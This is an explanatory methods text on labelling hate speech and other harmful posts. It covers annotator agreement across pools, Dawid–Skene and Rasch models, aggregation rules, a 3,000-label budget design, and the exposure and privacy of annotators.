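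A project can send posts about a group to at least two members of that group, including some posts that the pool unanimously labelled harmless. It should keep the members' labels separate, because they would probably be outvoted in a majority vote. Some evidence suggests that separate labels change what a filter learns. According to Dehghan and colleagues, a 2020 study by Akhtar and others sorted annotators by background and made separate gold labels for each group. Classifiers trained on one group's labels did better than those trained on everyone's combined labels, especially at finding hate. This doesn't prove that a group's labels are right, since a filter can also find more hate by flagging more of everything.

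A second pool can test for errors that the whole first pool shares. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, proposed a score for comparing two pools that labelled the same texts. It works like Cohen's κ, but every comparison takes one label from each pool:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how often two labels from different pools disagree about the same text. $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if each label came from a randomly chosen text. Dividing $\kappa_x$ by the square root of the product of the two pools' internal scores gives a normalised version, which is near 1 when people in different pools agree about as well as people in the same pool.

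For the 200 Lagos posts in the previous example, the annotators from Kano would have an internal κ of 0.86. Annotators from Lagos who recognised *aboki* and made the same number of slips on the same 15 hard posts would have an internal κ of 0.90. The κ between the two pools would be only 0.49, and the 40 *aboki* posts would account for most of the disagreement.

Wong and colleagues applied the score to four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

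| Emotion | Pools | Agreement within each pool | Agreement between pools | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

On contentment, raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other more than raters in either of the other two cities did, but their agreement with raters in those cities was no better than chance. A project that had hired only in Kuala Lumpur would have reported the highest agreement score of the three, so a high score within one group doesn't mean that other groups would agree with its labels. The scores don't show which city's raters were right, and the groups may simply have understood "contentment" differently.

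Relabelling a random sample is enough, as long as at least two people in the second pool label each text. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing people the project trusts for that pool. They also advise comparing the two pools' internal agreement scores, because much higher agreement in the first pool can be a sign of collusion or of guidelines that oversimplify the task. In a language with no second pool, posts where a model judge disagrees with the annotators could be given to an outsider to read, but someone qualified would still have to decide which label was right.

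### Publishing labels by person and by language

Disaggregated labels let others check and reverse a project's decisions. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, could reanalyse *AfriHate* because the project had published individual labels with anonymous identifiers. They report that in five of the languages with four votes per tweet, the label "hate" took priority when the votes split two and two. This makes hate look somewhat more common in those languages than a neutral tie-break would. A developer who prefers another rule can apply it to the individual labels, but couldn't recover the ties from gold labels alone.

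Each annotator's identifier also has to stay the same from text to text. Pandita and colleagues could study raters' habits only with datasets that had persistent identifiers, and they note that public benchmarks often omit them. If a project gives annotators new identifiers for every post, nobody can calculate self-agreement or see that one person flags twice as many posts as the others.

Projects should also report who labelled the texts, and how well they agreed, for each language slice. Onuoha and colleagues recorded separately who wrote the texts and who reviewed them, because a translated slice may have had careful native review while a slice written by a native speaker may have had none. A single average for agreement would hide differences between slices in the same project. In Belay and colleagues' figures for *AfriHate*, all of a tweet's annotators agreed on 81% of Zulu tweets but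 on only 36% of Somali ones, though part of the gap arises because four votes are less likely to be unanimous than three.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised the weighting method mentioned earlier to estimate errors in patient records without knowing the patients' true answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset, used the method in four steps, which for harm labels are:

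1. Use the annotators' votes to make a first guess at each post's label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that person misses harm and how often they flag harmless posts.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each post is to be harmful.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Each annotator's error rates form a table called a confusion matrix, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes in detail. The table separates misses from false alarms, which matters because many annotators make far more of one than the other.

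Suppose the method has estimated that 30% of posts are harmful. Annotator A recognises 90% of the harmful ones, B and C each recognise 60%, and all three wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts. A flags a post, but B and C don't. If the post is harmful, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95. Multiplying by the 30% and 70% shares gives about 0.043 and 0.032, so the post has a 58% chance of being harmful, even though a majority vote would label it harmless.

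Multiplying the three probabilities treats each vote as new evidence, which is correct only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption as part of the model. For example, B must be no more likely to miss a harmful post that C missed than one that C caught.

If B and C always give the same judgment, their two votes are only one piece of evidence. Counting it once changes the products to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95, which gives a 76% chance that the post is harmful. Dawid–Skene would still give 58%, because it counts their judgment twice.

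If every annotator makes the same mistake, it can't be detected from their labels alone. Suppose 40 of 100 posts from Lagos use *aboki* as an insult, but the three annotators from Kano label all 100 harmless. Their labels would be the same if none of the posts used it as an insult, so a method that uses only those labels must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Detecting the mistake requires other information, such as labels from a second pool of annotators or posts with trusted answers.

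Adding one annotator from Lagos doesn't automatically solve the problem. Whenever that person flags *aboki*, the two from Kano outvote them, so the first step labels the post harmless and the second counts the flag as a false alarm. The method may then give the Lagos annotator's labels less weight on every other post. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2026) warns that estimates of annotators' ability could be biased against people with valid minority views. A project team should therefore read the posts on which a low-scoring annotator disagreed with the others before giving that annotator's labels less weight.

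### Separating strict annotators from harmful posts

Some disagreement comes from people setting the bar for harm at different heights. A many-facet Rasch model estimates each annotator's bar separately from how harmful each post is. Kennedy and colleagues applied one to ten questions about each comment, covering insult, dehumanisation and support for violence, among other things:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

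The left side compares the probabilities of two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", where the higher answer means more hate. The comment's hatefulness is $\theta$. The other terms make a high answer less likely. They are the question's difficulty $\delta$, the extra step $\tau_k$ up to answer $k$, and the annotator's "severity" $\alpha$. In this model, a severe annotator needs stronger evidence before calling something hateful, which is nearly the opposite of the everyday meaning.

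On a yes-or-no question with $\delta$ and $\tau$ set to zero, an annotator with severity 0 answers "yes" 73% of the time for a comment with a score of 1, while an annotator with severity 2 does so 27% of the time. The two will often disagree even though both use the scale consistently. Kennedy and colleagues therefore care less about whether annotators agree than about whether each applies their own standard consistently.

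Having annotators label a common set of posts lets the model separate each annotator's threshold for flagging from the harmfulness of the posts. If one annotator flags 40 of the 100 common posts and another flags 20, the difference can't come from the posts, so the second annotator must have a higher threshold. When the second annotator later flags a post that the first hasn't seen, the model treats that flag as stronger evidence of harm than it would a flag from the first.

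Kennedy and colleagues reported a reliability of 94% for the comments' scores, based on ten answers from each of at least four people. A project with three yes-or-no votes per post could estimate how severe its annotators are from several hundred posts, but any single post's score would be rough.

Like Dawid–Skene, the model can't detect when the whole pool of annotators sets the bar for harm too high. If every comment's score and every annotator's severity rise by 1, $\theta - \alpha$ doesn't change, so the model predicts exactly the same labels. It can still show that one annotator has a higher bar than another.

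A single severity figure also can't describe someone who tolerates abuse of one group but not of others. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, looked for this and other patterns in nine language models' ratings of Kennedy and colleagues' set of comments by adding terms to the statistical model. The group a comment was about affected the language models' ratings differently from people's. Checking a pool of human annotators in the same way would require many posts about each group.

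Sachdeva and Boudol also found a problem that agreement scores didn't reveal. The language models' answers to a question about violence had a Krippendorff's α of 0.758, but the steps between the answers were out of order, so a higher answer didn't always require a more violent comment. The original researchers had already merged the human raters' answers to this question into two categories. A small project that asks annotators to rate intensity on a five-point scale may likewise find that they use only two or three points consistently.

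### Does the aggregation rule matter?

When annotators are about equally skilled, a majority vote is hard to improve on. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) identifies conditions under which it always gives the same labels as the best possible method. These conditions hold, for example, when three independent annotators are equally accurate, mislabel harmful and harmless items at the same rate, and label a set that is half harmful.

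Other rules for combining labels can do much better than majority voting when annotators miss more harm than they falsely report. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators of this kind, two of them adversarial, with three labels per item. Majority voting recovered the right label for 79.4% of items and Dawid–Skene for 88.1%. In another simulation without the adversarial annotators, the advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The simulated annotators presumably erred independently, as Dawid–Skene assumes, so the advantage should be smaller in a close-knit pool of annotators.

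The gains are smaller on real data. Wullschleger and colleagues compared aggregation methods on six crowd-labelled datasets of images, music and text, all with expert answers. Models related to the Rasch model, which estimate both the annotators' ability and the items' difficulty, gave the best labels on four datasets, but only by small margins. None of the datasets concerned hate speech, and the smallest crowd had 20 people. Dehghan and colleagues also found little difference between eight ways of breaking ties in their Turkish training data, with the resulting classifiers scoring from 81 to 84 on harmful versus harmless tweets. Discarding disputed tweets had lowered scores by about ten points on the same test.

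Belay and colleagues report a much larger effect on 13 hate-speech datasets, 12 of them from *AfriHate*. A classifier trained on majority labels averaged a macro F1 of 61.2 and was not the best in any language. One that learned separate sets of labels from individual annotators, or from groups of annotators who tended to agree, averaged 73.9.

That result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the majority-label classifier scored only 21.0 in Zulu, about what it would get by giving every tweet the same label, so its training had probably failed. Without Zulu, the gap shrinks from 12.7 points to 8.0. Second, Belay and colleagues scored every classifier against the majority labels. The comparison therefore shows that individual labels helped a classifier predict the majority's opinion, which is useful, but it doesn't show whether they made its predictions more correct.

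In the Spanish racism data, the volunteers gave 9,291 labels to 5,672 messages, and 59% of messages had only one label, so there was often nothing to aggregate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues trained classifiers on every individual label, on each message's average label, and on an average that also gave 15% weight to the number of labels.

The classifier trained on weighted averages of the labels did best, with an F1 of 0.868 against 0.848 for the one trained on individual labels. Those figures average two tests. The larger used the volunteers' own labels, and the other used 59 messages that the organisers had supplied for evaluation. From the published percentages, the individual-label classifier made five mistakes on the 59 messages, the weighted version six and the plain-average version eight. The individual-label classifier missed three racist messages, while the weighted version missed none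 but wrongly flagged six. This second test is too small to be a basis for choosing among the three methods.

The classifiers generally did better when even weak support was enough to count a message as racist. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest that most volunteers were too permissive because they had no experience of racism, but say they would need more annotators and more information about them to confirm this.

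They also report a κ of only about 0.01 between volunteers, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If the labels were that close to random, a classifier could hardly have predicted held-out individual labels with an F1 of about 0.8. Always answering "racist" would score about 0.65. The calculation may have counted pairs of volunteers with few or no messages in common as not agreeing. Having all 24 people label the same 50 messages would have shown how much they agreed, and would have taken 1,200 labels, or 13% of the total.

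### Spending 3,000 labels

Suppose a project can pay for 3,000 labels and has six qualified speakers, two from each of three networks. It could divide the work like this:

| Part of the budget | Labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 800 posts, each labelled by one speaker from every network | 2,400 | Agreement between networks |
| 100 of those posts, relabelled by the other three speakers | 300 | Agreement within networks and between two full panels |
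| 50 posts repeated by each speaker | 300 | Self-agreement |

Each speaker gives 500 labels. There are eight ways to choose one speaker from each network, and the project should give 100 posts to each combination so that no two people always work together. Each of the 800 posts then has a gold label based on a vote from every network. The votes also show where one network differs from the other two, such as on a particular insult.

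The 100 relabelled posts have labels from all six speakers, so they serve as a common set. The speakers form two complete panels, each with one person per network, so the project can measure the reliability of the gold labels directly by checking how often the panels' majority labels match. If they match on 88 of the 100 posts, the agreement rate is 88%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

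The 50 repeats should come at least two weeks after the first labels. For one speaker with 80% self-agreement, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the repeats will reveal only serious inconsistency in an individual. For all six speakers combined, the margin is roughly 4.5 points.

The parts are most useful in combination. Here are two possible outcomes:

| Labels that match when the same post goes to | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
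|---|---|---|
| The same speaker twice | 90% | 90% |
| Two speakers from one network | 86% | 73% |
| Two speakers from different networks | 72% | 72% |

In the first outcome, people agree with others in their network almost as often as they agree with themselves, but much less often with people in other networks. The project should look for an insult or a rule that the networks understand differently, and recruit from additional networks if it can. In the second outcome, two people from the same network disagree as much as two people from different networks, so clearer guidelines or more annotators of any background would probably help more than recruiting from additional networks.

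The project could instead have bought one label for each of 3,000 posts. Assigning the posts at random would still have shown whether one speaker flagged more than another, but not which posts they disagreed about, whether anyone contradicted themselves or whether the networks had different standards. If each speaker mislabelled 20% of posts, 600 of the 3,000 labels would be wrong, and nothing in the data would show it. At the same error rate, with three votes per post and independent errors between networks, about 83 of the 800 gold labels would be wrong.

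The advantage of labeling each post once is that annotators can cover more posts. An insult that appears in one post in a thousand has a 95% chance of turning up among 3,000 posts but only a 55% chance among 800. A project that mainly needs training data could first have annotators label overlapping sets of posts, fix any problems this reveals, and then label further posts once each.

The overlapping design also works badly if harm is rare. If 5% of posts are harmful, a random common set of 100 would contain about five harmful ones, too few to measure agreement on harm. The project should choose some of the 100 from posts that at least one speaker flagged, and report how it chose them. Neither way of spending the money would reveal a mistake that all six speakers make. To find such mistakes, the project would have to reserve some of the labeling for people outside the three networks, especially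 members of groups that the posts attack.

### Exposure and privacy

Onuoha and colleagues found that annotator agreement scores were missing most often for the lowest-resource language in a collection, sometimes because the project wanted to spare annotators prolonged exposure to abuse. This is a good reason not to have three people read every post, but a weaker reason to check nothing, since having one more person relabel a sample of 100 posts adds only 100 readings.

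In a small pool, each annotator has to read more posts. Kennedy and colleagues' crowd workers each read 26 comments, while the three Zulu annotators in *AfriHate* each labelled over 4,000 tweets. At about 24 seconds per post, the speed of the native Amharic speakers described earlier, the 500 labels in the budget example would take a little over three hours. A project can spread this work over several days, mix in harmless posts and let people skip a post or stop without losing pay. Reviewers from targeted groups need the tightest limits, because they are reading abuse about themselves. Each could receive a small sample that includes the posts on which their opinion is most likely to matter, rather than every post about their group.

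Publishing individual labels also risks exposing the annotators. With six annotators, a file that lists each person's gender, region and network may describe every one of them uniquely. Removing those details isn't always enough, because a colleague who remembers how someone labelled one post can find that label in the file, read off the annotator's identifier and see that person's other 499 labels. In a country at war, a record that a named person called one side's slogans hateful could put that person in danger.

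The documentation for the Spanish dataset names the 24 volunteers, and the labels include a persistent identifier for each one. The Uli project published individual labels and named nearly all its annotators as co-authors. This credits the annotators but also lets readers narrow down who gave each label to five or six people per language. Annotators may reasonably accept this, as long as the project explains beforehand what others could work out.

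A project can make annotators harder to identify by describing the pool only as a whole, for example as "two speakers from each of three regions", and by leaving out timestamps. Belay and colleagues needed only anonymous identifiers to group annotators by how they labelled. If releasing individual labels is still too dangerous, the project can share them only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone, and publish the pairwise agreement scores, the self-agreement scores and the number of votes behind each gold label. Outsiders could then judge how far to trust the dataset, although they couldn't try another aggregation rule.
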